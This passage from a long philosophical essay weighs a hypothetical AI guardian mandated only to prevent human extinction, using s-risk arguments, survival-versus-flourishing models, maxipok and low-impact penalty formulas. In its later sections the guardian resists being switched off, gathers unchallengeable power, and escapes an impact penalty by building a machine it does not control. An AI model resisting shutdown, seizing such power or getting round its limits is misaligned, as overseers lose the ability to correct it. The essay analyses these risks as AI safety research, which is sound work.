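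The second premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. Baumann argues that the probability is not negligible, mainly because s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways. If there are twenty independent scenarios, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. That is just above the roughly 9 per cent at which the guardian starts to do harm in the first example, if extinction counts as zero. But if each scenario has a 0.05 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is only about 1 per cent. Adding up scenarios therefore helps the argument only if someone can show that the separate chances are not tiny.

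Indifferent processes have already caused suffering on a smaller scale. Economic incentives led to factory farming, and evolution produced widespread suffering among wild animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that such a process might also create happiness by accident, but considers this less likely because the things people value are complex and there are probably many more ways to produce strong suffering than happiness.

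*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) also gives reasons for optimism. Many people try to do good, and few want to cause harm for its own sake. Better technology should make it easier for people to get what they want without causing suffering. Meat grown from cells, for example, might replace factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect that humanity's descendants will mostly care about the welfare of others and have the means to act on it.

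Even the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the future probably contains more happiness than suffering in expectation, and perhaps quite a bit more, if the two have equal weight. But it thinks people who put the ratio at a million to one are overconfident. Almost nobody would have reason to object to the guardian at that ratio, but if it were ten to one, anyone who gave suffering more than ten times the weight of happiness would.

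Baumann acknowledges the danger of letting a tiny chance of an enormous harm decide everything, and endorses only a moderate focus on s-risks. But a defender of the guardian cannot easily dismiss s-risks on these grounds, because the best argument for a very sensitive trigger multiplies a small risk of extinction by 10¹⁶ future lives. Anyone who accepts that calculation has to take small chances of astronomical suffering seriously too.

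Writers who worry about s-risks do not generally conclude that anyone should bring about extinction. In the *Discussion Thread* of a 2025 EA Forum debate, one participant thought the far future was bad on average, so reducing extinction risk "just multiplies" the harm. Another asked why people should not then work to increase the risk. The first replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends cooperating with people who try to prevent extinction while working to make the future less dangerous.

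### Whether the guardian would change the odds

The third premise is too strong, because the guardian would prevent some mass suffering while preventing extinction. It would stop an indifferent superintelligence that could overpower it, and so prevent any suffering that machine would have caused. It would also stop the most dangerous wars, and Knutsson considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for s-risks. Its narrow mandate would also keep anyone from extorting it by threatening to torture people, since their suffering would not affect its decisions.

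Other ways of preventing extinction could make terrible futures more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of disaster shelters, which may help humanity survive but leave the people who rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races. The guardian would run the same risk if it let a virus kill nearly everyone and protected a colony of 40,000, but not if it stopped the virus in the laboratory.

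A guardian that minimised extinction risk might also scatter people across many planets, so that no single disaster could reach them all. Tomasik (2011) thinks in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* that settling space would probably increase total suffering. A guardian with a threshold rule would have less reason to encourage space settlement.

The worlds the guardian rescues may also be worse than average. MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that a world in need of rescue from extinction is more likely to be uncoordinated, badly directed or vulnerable in the long run. Suppose the values are still 10 and −100 and the risk of extinction is still 20 per cent, but the chance of a terrible future is 5 per cent for worlds that would have survived anyway and 15 per cent for rescued worlds.

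The first group is then worth 4.5 units on average and the rescued worlds −6.5. The expected value is 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 without the guardian and 3.6 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 2.3 with it. The future is still good on average, but the guardian makes it worse. How far this applies depends on the threat. An asteroid is as likely to hit a well-run world as a badly run one, whereas nuclear war is more likely in a world that was already going wrong.

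Knutsson proposes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The guardian's builders could adopt this as a limit on its methods, but they would have to word it carefully. In the first example, without the guardian, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and an 8 per cent overall chance of surviving into a terrible future. Guaranteeing survival raises the chance of a terrible future to 10 per cent, so a guardian that took the limit literally could not stop even the virus. A better version would forbid methods that make a terrible future more likely if humanity survives. To follow it, the guardian would have to forecast suffering as well as extinction, and know which animals and machines can suffer.

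## Survival with most of the future's value lost

Suppose none of the terrible futures happens. A hundred billion people live on Earth and perhaps beyond it, all happy, free and at peace. They have repaired the damage to nature, and hardly any animal or machine suffers. The guardian would have nothing to do in this world. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call it a common-sense utopia, but argue that even this world might achieve only a tiny share of what humanity could have.

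Bostrom calls such a loss unconsummated realisation, a form of flawed realisation in which humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. His examples include the world of machines without consciousness, a world whose minds are far less happy than they could have been, and a world with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient. Nobody has to intend such an outcome. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but turned out to be dismally flawed.

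### How a pleasant world falls short

Moorhouse and MacAskill's simplest example of lost value is a civilisation that stays small. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Its citizens might never see this as a failure, because a larger civilisation would not make their own lives better.

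Other mistakes concern who lives in the future and how. People might own digital minds as they now own software, leaving most minds in existence with much worse lives than they could have had. If people gave digital minds the vote instead, those minds might soon outnumber people and run everything, which would be a grave loss if human values have some special importance. A civilisation might also fill space with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. This would be magnificent if only experience matters, but close to worthless if those matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not choose between these views. They argue that a society often has no safe option that every reasonable view would accept.

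They also offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. The average future has a value of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. The average future is therefore roughly 6 or 7 per cent as good as one of the best. This result depends on multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the five scores instead, a single failure would lower it by at most 0.2.

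Moorhouse and MacAskill define these percentages using gambles. A future is worth 10 per cent of the best if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who puts the common-sense utopia at 10 per cent should therefore give it up for a gamble with an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would refuse, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

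They reply that views on which a good future is easy to reach also have problems. Such a view must cap value low enough that a pleasant world already comes close to the maximum. If the cap applies to the whole universe, which may hold a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again nearly proportional to its resources. If the cap applies only to what humanity adds, the problem depends on how the view counts bad things. If it caps good and bad separately, a single star system full of misery could cancel half the value of a civilisation that spans the reachable universe. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness have a total value of zero, but adding one pleasant planetary system makes the total nearly ideal.

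These are serious difficulties for a cap, but the gamble with an 89 per cent chance of extinction is at least as hard to accept. Someone who rejects that gamble could reasonably conclude that no single formula captures how good a future is. The rest of the paper's argument matters to people who think a pleasant future could still be far from the best one.

### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill compares the two kinds of loss with a simple model:

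V = S × F

V is the expected value of the future, as a share of the best feasible future. S is the chance of surviving this century, and F is flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He suggests S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 as an illustration close to his own view, which gives V = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Perfect survival would raise V to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would add as much value as removing every threat to survival. The ratio between the two gains grows as S rises and F falls, reaching 361 when S is 0.95 and F is 0.05.

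The comparison can also go the other way. Perfect survival gains (1 − S)F, and perfect flourishing gains S(1 − F). Survival is therefore the bigger problem when

(1 − S)F > S(1 − F).

Multiplying out gives F − SF > S − SF, which is true exactly when F > S. Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, and survivors would on average achieve half of what was possible. Perfect survival then gains 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and perfect flourishing gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In his forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. He cites two estimates of extinction risk this century: about 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 1 per cent from a survey of superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). He also cites Toby Ord's figure of 16 per cent for all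 existential risk.

People who want to build a guardian probably assume a lower S. If Bostrom's urn holds a black ball and nobody can police the world well enough, S may be far below 0.8. The guardian would also make other people's efforts to raise F more valuable. Each percentage point they add to F raises V by 0.8 points when S is 0.8, and by a full point when S is 1. So the figure of 36 compares the sizes of two problems, but doesn't show that building a machine to solve the smaller one is a bad idea.

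### What this guardian would add

The model overstates what an extinction-only guardian would achieve. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), "surviving" means avoiding any near-total loss of value this century, so permanent disempowerment counts as a failure to survive even if billions of people stay alive. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which sets out the model in full, defines near-total loss as a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The guardian prevents only the failures that involve extinction.

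Suppose that extinction makes up a quarter of the 20 per cent danger, and disempowerment or something similar makes up the rest. By preventing extinction alone, the guardian then raises S from 0.8 to 0.85 at most, and V rises by 0.005 instead of 0.02. The gain may be somewhat larger, because the guardian would also stop a hostile superintelligence that could overpower it. In the example where survival was the bigger problem, the same split cuts the guardian's gain from 0.4 to 0.1, which is no more than the gain from perfect flourishing.

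The other correction is needed because MacAskill expects the worlds that the guardian rescues to flourish less than average. Forethought assumes that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F still averages 10 per cent and the risk 20 per cent, as before. But 95 per cent of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so a rescued future is worth on average only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent of the best future.

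| What the calculation assumes | Gain in V from the guardian |
|---|---|
| It prevents every failure to survive, and rescued worlds are average | 0.02 |
| It prevents only extinction, a quarter of the danger | 0.005 |
| It prevents every failure, but rescued worlds flourish less | 0.0038 |
| It prevents only extinction, and rescued worlds flourish less | About 0.001 |

On these invented numbers, the two corrections together remove about 95 per cent of the guardian's benefit. The link between danger and bad government could be weaker than this, and there is also an argument that the worlds in most danger from AI are the ones most worth saving. If very efficient AI algorithms exist, AI may advance too fast for people to control, but a civilisation that survived could create more value with each unit of computing power. Forethought finds this argument less convincing than the one about badly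 run worlds, but calls the matter debatable.

Forethought also points out that the universe could still have value after human extinction. It thinks that if a pandemic killed only Homo sapiens, another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years available. It gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth survived. A guardian that protected only humans would therefore save less than the whole value of the future, unless that value depends on humans enjoying it.

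### What maxipok recommends

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Like the guardian's mandate, it puts avoiding disaster ahead of improving a world that is already safe. But it is broader than a mandate to prevent only extinction, because an OK outcome also excludes unrecovered collapse, permanent tyranny and "unconsummated realisation", in which humanity develops mature technology but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have.

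Suppose that without a guardian there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 20 per cent chance of some other existential catastrophe and a 70 per cent chance of an OK outcome. An extinction-only guardian removes the risk of extinction. If the worlds it saves turn out like the other surviving worlds, the chance of an OK outcome rises to 70/90, or about 78 per cent. A broader guardian that halved both risks would raise it to 85 per cent. By maxipok, the broader guardian is better, although it leaves a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. If the narrow guardian made tyranny easier, and so raised the chance of the other catastrophes to 31 per cent, the chance of an OK outcome would fall to 69 per cent, and by maxipok it would be better to have no guardian.

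The Max-PS rule comes closer to the guardian's mandate. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, describes it as maximising the probability that "human-originating civilization" survives. The rule would make sense if every other event eventually stopped mattering, as dictatorships fell and wars faded from memory. On that view, everything the guardian permits would be temporary. But the rule would suit only a guardian with a successor definition of humanity, since a civilisation of AI systems that had replaced everyone would still have originated with humans.

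MacAskill and Assadi reject the belief behind Max-PS because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the first division of space might also last. Star systems are so far apart that their owners could perhaps hold them against much stronger attackers, by surrounding them with dust clouds or threatening to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. One reader replied that even an AI ruler would keep learning, and that new evidence might change its beliefs or the meaning of the concepts that define its goals. But a regime could move away from its founder's values without adopting good ones.

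### Whether the future is all or nothing

Maxipok is a poor guide if many futures fall between the catastrophic and the excellent. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. A defender of the extinction-only guardian needs the much stronger assumption that nearly every future in which humanity survives is very good.

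One argument for Dichotomy compares good societies to objects near a planet, which either escape its gravity or fall all the way in. A civilisation decent enough to achieve 1 per cent of what is possible might keep improving until it achieved 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi give the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The value of the resulting world could be almost anything, depending on what the dictator happened to want.

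Another argument that futures fall into two groups assumes a low cap on value, which would put most surviving civilisations close to the maximum. MacAskill and Assadi object that bad things have no plausible cap, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures would then spread over a long range of bad outcomes instead of forming two groups.

The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". A civilisation would achieve nearly all possible value by making it and almost none by making anything else. The evidence is thin. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences are far better than the rest. But perceived brightness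 and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they argue that Dichotomy could fail even if valorium exists. If groups that make valorium control 30 per cent of space and the others make nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the best possible future. Giving the valorium-making groups a few more star systems would improve it without averting any catastrophe.

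A reader of the paper thought that dividing up space might support Dichotomy instead. With a vast number of independent territories, good and bad choices would average out, and almost every future would have a similar total value. Suppose that a million territories each have a 10 per cent chance of using their resources perfectly and otherwise achieve nothing. The total will almost always be very close to 10 per cent of the maximum, so surviving until people had settled space would matter most. The argument holds if the territories choose independently. But if most of them inherit the same constitution, or take advice from the same few AI systems, an early decision could change the average for all of them.

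Another reader objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it cannot be false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules they might realistically follow. The objection is reasonable, since Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. This reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most harmful lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then still give good advice in most cases, but the extinction-only mandate would look worse, because the guardian would permit nearly all of those lock-ins.

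### Whether survivors would choose well

The guardian's defenders can still hope that people who stay alive will work out what is worth doing. People can sometimes achieve an unlikely outcome by aiming for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. If survivors aimed at a very good future with similar care, F might be much higher than 0.1.

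The essay considers two ways this could happen. Most people might come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, or only some might, and they could trade with everyone else. Suppose a tenth of humanity cares about distant galaxies and the rest cares mainly about life near home. The first group could give up its share of the Earth in return for the galaxies, and both groups would get most of what they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the more likely way, but threats could ruin it. One side might threaten to create whatever the other most hates unless the other hands over its resources. The night watchman would block this extortion, but the extinction-only guardian would permit it.

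Great wealth might also help. People have only so much use for houses and holidays, so someone who owned a galaxy might spend nearly all of it on moral aims, even if they had cared little about those aims before. MacAskill and Assadi reply that moral aims can be mistaken. For example, the owner might cover the galaxy with temples to a god. Some selfish desires also have no limit, since people who each want to be the richest person alive will always want more.

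One of their readers was more hopeful about people who want to do whatever is right but haven't settled what that is. Such people would have reason to pool their evidence, which should bring their opinions closer together. That seems plausible, but as the reader acknowledged, pooling evidence will not settle a dispute between someone committed to helping cows and someone committed to helping chickens. Even people who came to agree could still be wrong. The guardian neither helps nor prevents this search for better values, and it would not stop a regime from banning it.

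### Whether a guardian should promote flourishing

Even if flourishing matters more than survival, promoting it may be a bad job for a machine with unrivalled power. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving flourishing as the best argument against his own position. Forethought guesses that progress on flourishing is 10 to 100 times harder than progress on survival, but that flourishing is also more neglected by about the same factor, so the two roughly cancel out. Neglect is a reason for a donor or researcher to choose flourishing, because extra effort goes further where few people are working. That reason doesn't apply to a guardian, which would not be short of effort, so its builders would still have to worry about the difficulty.

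Some of that difficulty is political. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but a fair division of space needs many governments to agree. A guardian could impose a division, but many people would fear that. MacAskill says people have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. If the builders told a guardian to maximise happiness and happiness turned out to be only part of what matters, it might fill the galaxies with happiness machines and prevent anyone from correcting the error.

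Commenters on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* disagreed about which aim is more robust. One argued for flourishing, because survival is good only if the future is good. Another replied that specific plans to promote flourishing are often risky. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse but could leave humans hopelessly outnumbered. This commenter thought preventing extinction often looks like one of the most robust things anyone can do. MacAskill accepted both points.

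This is a good argument against telling the guardian to create the best possible future, but a weaker one against letting it stop the worst lock-ins, which it could do without knowing what the best future is. A defender could also deny that a merely pleasant future is a loss anyone has to prevent. A participant in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against thinking of a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren or hollow, because the present world with all its pain removed might be worth no more. A guardian that preserved such a world would still have protected something precious.

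### If the future is short

All these comparisons assume that the future is enormous. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, doubts that preventing a catastrophe now would secure such a large future, because humanity faces new risks in every century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

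If the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to complete only 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries. With ten billion people each living a hundred years, that comes to about 40 billion future lives, a tiny fraction of Bostrom's 10¹⁶. Removing the risk for this century alone would add only one century to the total.

In the SF model, the length of the future doesn't change how survival compares with flourishing, since a shorter future reduces the gains from both equally. But a shorter future does give the people alive now more relative weight. Eight billion deaths are negligible compared with 10¹⁶ lives but not compared with 40 billion, so Thorstad's doubts strengthen the ordinary reason for preventing extinction, that it would kill everyone.

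Much of Thorstad's criticism also doesn't apply to a permanent guardian, because the guardian would reduce the risk in every later century as well as this one. But Thorstad deliberately leaves out catastrophes that people survive, and the guardian would not prevent those. Suppose it removed all risk of extinction, but each century still carried a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible dictatorship or loss of control to AI. Humans might then live on Earth for a billion years, but on average they would lose their chance of a good future after about ten thousand years.

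## Whether the narrow mandate is safer to build

The guardian's builders might accept all these gaps in return for a machine they could trust. The argument that a narrow mandate makes the guardian safe has three premises. Preventing extinction is a single goal, so people can specify and check it more easily than human values as a whole. A guardian with only this goal rarely acts, so it makes fewer mistakes. Its mistakes also do less damage than those of a machine that tries to run the world well.

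### A shorter list of goals

Goertzel thought his AI Nanny would be "significantly less difficult" to build than an AI that would very probably create a good future. An AI that made itself vastly more intelligent than its makers might lose its original goals, and nobody knew how to prevent that. He expected the nanny's inhibitions against changing itself to avoid this problem, so he saw building it as a very large engineering project that needed no philosophical breakthrough. Critics asked how anyone could state even the nanny's goals precisely. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and admitted that the nanny might misread even its instruction to stay open to correction.

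According to Turchin and colleagues, Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that making a nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. For example, a nanny would still have to interpret its instructions as its makers meant them, and follow that meaning even when it found an easier way to satisfy the wording. Turchin and colleagues agree that a superintelligent nanny would raise "exactly the same problems" as any other powerful AI. They are more hopeful about a weaker system that could control AI research while remaining under human control.

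An extinction-only guardian has fewer goals than Goertzel's nanny, so its builders don't have to define disease, scarcity or a good life. But Goertzel was optimistic mainly because the nanny would not improve itself much, and a guardian that has to stop rival superintelligences may not be able to limit itself that way. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* says that its machine "can and should self-improve", so that other AIs can advance without overtaking it. The builders could forbid self-improvement only if the guardian kept every other AI below its own level for as long as it existed.

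*Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes another kind of limited AI. It carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom calls such a machine a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A genie could carry out an order to cure a disease, but an instruction to make the world good would need a sovereign.

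A genie may be easier to make safe because it can ask its users what they meant, before and during the work. It also needs only enough power for a task of limited duration. Its makers have less to describe, since describing a safe cure for cancer is hard but probably easier than describing everything people value. *Task AGI* suggests that building a genie might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

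The extinction-only guardian is a sovereign. Its goal is short, like a genie's, but it lacks most of a genie's other advantages. Its work covers the whole world and never ends. It has to be stronger than any rival, and it may have only minutes to act, too little time to consult anyone.

The builders could make a genie instead and order it to destroy each dangerous virus as people discovered it. But whoever gave the orders could also tell it to destroy their opponents, and *Task AGI* warns that the temptation to do so would last as long as they used the genie. With a sovereign, the temptation arises mainly during development, before anyone has such power. The guardian's independence would protect people from its operators, but it would also make an error in its goals much harder to correct.

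### "And do nothing else"

Counting living people is much easier than measuring how well they live, so the goal is fairly simple, but limiting the methods is difficult. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a puzzle from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. An AI that could make the strawberries would be powerful enough to do enormous damage in the process, so safety depends on the instruction to do nothing else. The guardian similarly has to use the smallest intervention that works, and its builders have to define what counts as smallest.

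Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, try to define it with a penalty:

U = u − μR

Here u is how well the AI achieves its goal, R is how much it changes the world, and μ is how heavily that change counts against it. To estimate R, the AI compares the world with one in which nobody had switched it on. It might consider billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers, and incur a penalty if its presence made them predictably different. The hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of these facts, so nobody would have to list every harm in advance.

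But preventing extinction changes the world about as much as anything could. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it. They suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate on the assumption that the other is switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each AI predicts that it will have little effect, but together they deflect the asteroid. The method fails if either AI detects that the other is running, and a guardian that watched the whole world would almost certainly detect this.

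A smaller penalty would let the guardian act, but it would also permit drastic methods. Suppose u is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not. On an invented scale that adds impacts together, saving everyone scores 1,000 and seizing control of every government scores another 10. The guardian has a reason to save humanity only if 1 − 1,000μ is above zero, so μ must be less than 0.001. At μ = 0.0005, a rescue is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and seizing the governments adds a penalty of 0.0005 × 10 = 0.005. The guardian would therefore seize them if this raised its chance of success by more than one percentage point. The builders could give the loss of political freedom a much higher score, but they would then be deciding how much freedom is worth.

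They also have to choose what the guardian compares the world with. Naiff and Goel discuss three options, and each causes problems for a guardian.

| Comparison | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The world as it was on the guardian's first day | The guardian resists later changes, including those people want |
| The world as it would be if nobody had ever switched the guardian on | After one rescue, this is a world without people, so everyone alive counts as a side effect |
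| The world as it would be if the guardian did nothing from now on | People may depend on the guardian, so doing nothing may itself be a disaster |

Naiff and Goel illustrate the last problem with a self-driving car that is about to enter a bend. If it does nothing, it crashes.

Measuring impact against a world that never had a guardian is more alarming, because the guardian could lower its impact by undoing part of its own rescue. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then takes "offsetting actions" to keep the annual number of deaths constant. The guardian could not undo a whole rescue without failing to prevent extinction, but it could let everyone die except a viable colony. The impact penalty would favour saving only that small colony over saving everyone.

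The builders could exempt the consequences of success from the penalty. *Low impact*, the Alignment Forum's copy of the same entry, shows why this allows too much. If an AI has to paint every car pink, its makers want people to be able to notice the new colour, but they don't want the paint to contain tiny self-copying machines. Both are consequences of painting the cars, and only a judgement about good and bad separates them. The same problem arises with any physical measure of impact. Naiff and Goel point out that if impact means the amount of matter moved, a slight shift in the planets' orbits counts as a far larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth.

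*Low impact* allows that the idea may have a simple core an AI could learn, or that a short list of permitted consequences might be enough. A guardian with a broader mandate would need similar limits on its methods, as well as definitions of tyranny, genocide and whatever else it had to prevent. The narrow mandate is therefore easier to specify, but its builders would still have to decide which side effects matter, and that requires many of the value judgements they hoped to avoid.

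### How often the guardian would be wrong

A guardian that seldom intervenes still has to judge everything it watches. Suppose it monitors a billion activities, such as experiments, shipments and computer runs, and one in a million is a real extinction threat. Suppose also that it detects 99.9 per cent of the real threats and raises a false alarm over 0.01 per cent of the harmless activities.

The guardian can expect to stop 999 of the 1,000 real threats, but it also intervenes in about 100,000 of the 999,999,000 harmless activities. About 99 per cent of its interventions therefore disrupt people whose activities could not have caused extinction.

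The narrow mandate does not reduce the number of these mistakes. Suppose a broader guardian watches the same activities with the same accuracy, but also has to stop lesser catastrophes, so that one activity in 10,000 falls within its mandate.

| | Extinction-only guardian | Broader guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats within its mandate | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Real threats stopped | 999 | 99,900 |
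| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Interventions that hit a real threat | About 1% | About 50% |

The extinction-only guardian intervenes about half as often, but only because it leaves the lesser catastrophes alone. Both machines wrongly disrupt about the same number of people. The narrow one would have an advantage if it could monitor fewer activities. If it could find all 1,000 threats among only 100 million activities, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and about 9 per cent of its interventions would target a real threat. It could ignore prisons and most armies, for example, but not small rented laboratories, because one of them might contain the virus.

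The guardian can also err by missing a real threat, and one miss is enough to end humanity. If it stops each threat with 99.9 per cent reliability, its chance of stopping all 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it could miss no more than about one threat in 100,000. A more sensitive detector usually produces more false alarms, and an extinction-only guardian has little reason to avoid them, because wrongly destroying a laboratory does not count against its goal.

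A second check would help. Suppose the guardian rechecks every alarm with an independent test that clears 99 per cent of harmless activities and detects 99.9 per cent of real threats. About 1,000 false alarms would remain, so roughly half of its interventions would be justified, but it would miss about two real threats instead of one. The second test would add much less if both tests relied on the same mistaken theory of how a virus spreads.

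The guardian would also have trouble learning from experience. Once it has destroyed a suspicious virus, nobody can observe whether the virus would have killed everyone, so a false alarm may look the same as a rescue. Its builders also can't test it on real extinctions, so they would have to rely on simulations and smaller threats. *Low impact* warns that an AI may behave safely while its model of the world is simple and become dangerous once it understands more. A broader guardian would face these problems too, but it would deal with smaller disasters more often, and its builders could learn from cases where it had failed to act.

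### Power set by the hardest threat

The damage a guardian could do by mistake depends mostly on how powerful it is, and the hardest threat in its mandate determines how powerful it has to be. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that raiding a hidden laboratory takes a power of 5, stopping an invasion takes 20 and stopping a hostile superintelligence takes 100. A guardian that has to stop all three needs a power of 100, and it still needs 100 if invasions are removed from its mandate. The broader guardian may need more robots, since it might have to handle several invasions at once, but neither guardian can be weaker than the strongest rival it has to defeat.

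Leaving most crimes out of the guardian's mandate does not spare people from surveillance either, because it cannot tell that an activity is harmless until it has looked at it. The guardian also needs enough force to break into a guarded laboratory, disable a country's missiles and shut down a data centre against its owner's will. These abilities would be just as useful for imposing a government as for preventing extinction.

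The guardian would also have to resist being switched off, because anyone who wanted to kill everyone would have a reason to disable it first. But it might not be able to tell this person from an engineer who had found a serious fault. Goertzel considered what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw soon after switching on the nanny, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his whole reply was "Oops." He had already advised people to learn how the machine behaved before giving it too much power, but a weaker machine may not behave like one that can overpower its makers.

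Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* shows how much power it could take to enforce even a very short set of rules. It proposes that every inhabited star system should have a government that enforces three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe and do not create astronomical suffering. Distance would make it impossible to punish an offence in time, so the enforcers would have to prevent offences. Forethought therefore wants each enforcer to be "unchallengeable" and perfectly reliable. It accepts that nobody can build one today, but suggests that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make it possible.

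Some proposed safety measures would prevent the guardian from gaining this power, and with it the ability to do its job. Naiff and Goel describe a measure that penalises an AI for changing its own ability to achieve various goals:

Impact = Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅)

Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. Suppose Qᵢ(∅) is 10, 10 and 20 for three goals. If raiding a laboratory changes these values to 10, 10 and 21, the impact is 1/40, or 0.025. If building a worldwide surveillance network changes them to 15, 18 and 37, the impact is 30/40, or 0.75. A penalty strong enough to stop the network would still allow the raid, but without the network the guardian might never find the laboratory. The guardian might also escape the penalty by building a second machine that it did not control, because the formula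 covers only the guardian's own abilities.

Gaining this much power would be dangerous even with a perfect mandate. Turchin and colleagues note that if an American guardian disabled a Chinese AI project, international law might treat that as an act of war. Even the plan to build such a machine could provoke a nuclear strike. If other countries' AIs were already advanced enough to fight back, humanity could perish in the war between them and the guardian. An agreement in advance would reduce this danger, and countries might accept a narrow mandate more readily than a broad one. But a rival could not be sure that the machine would keep to the agreement once it was strong enough to ignore it.

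*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that an AI singleton could keep "a monopoly on hard power" for ever without deciding other aspects of the future. A guardian that only prevents extinction would fit this description if it worked as intended. But the mandate would restrain the guardian only if the guardian understood and accepted it. If its builders got its goals wrong, it would have all the power of a broader guardian and no effective limit on how it used that power.

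A narrow mandate therefore makes some mistakes less harmful, but not the worst ones. A narrow guardian that correctly understands its duty may still wreck a harmless laboratory. A broader guardian may overthrow a decent government because it wrongly expects a permanent tyranny, an error the narrow mandate would prevent. But the narrow mandate would not protect against a guardian that decided that keeping a small colony alive was enough, or that everyone should live under permanent guard.

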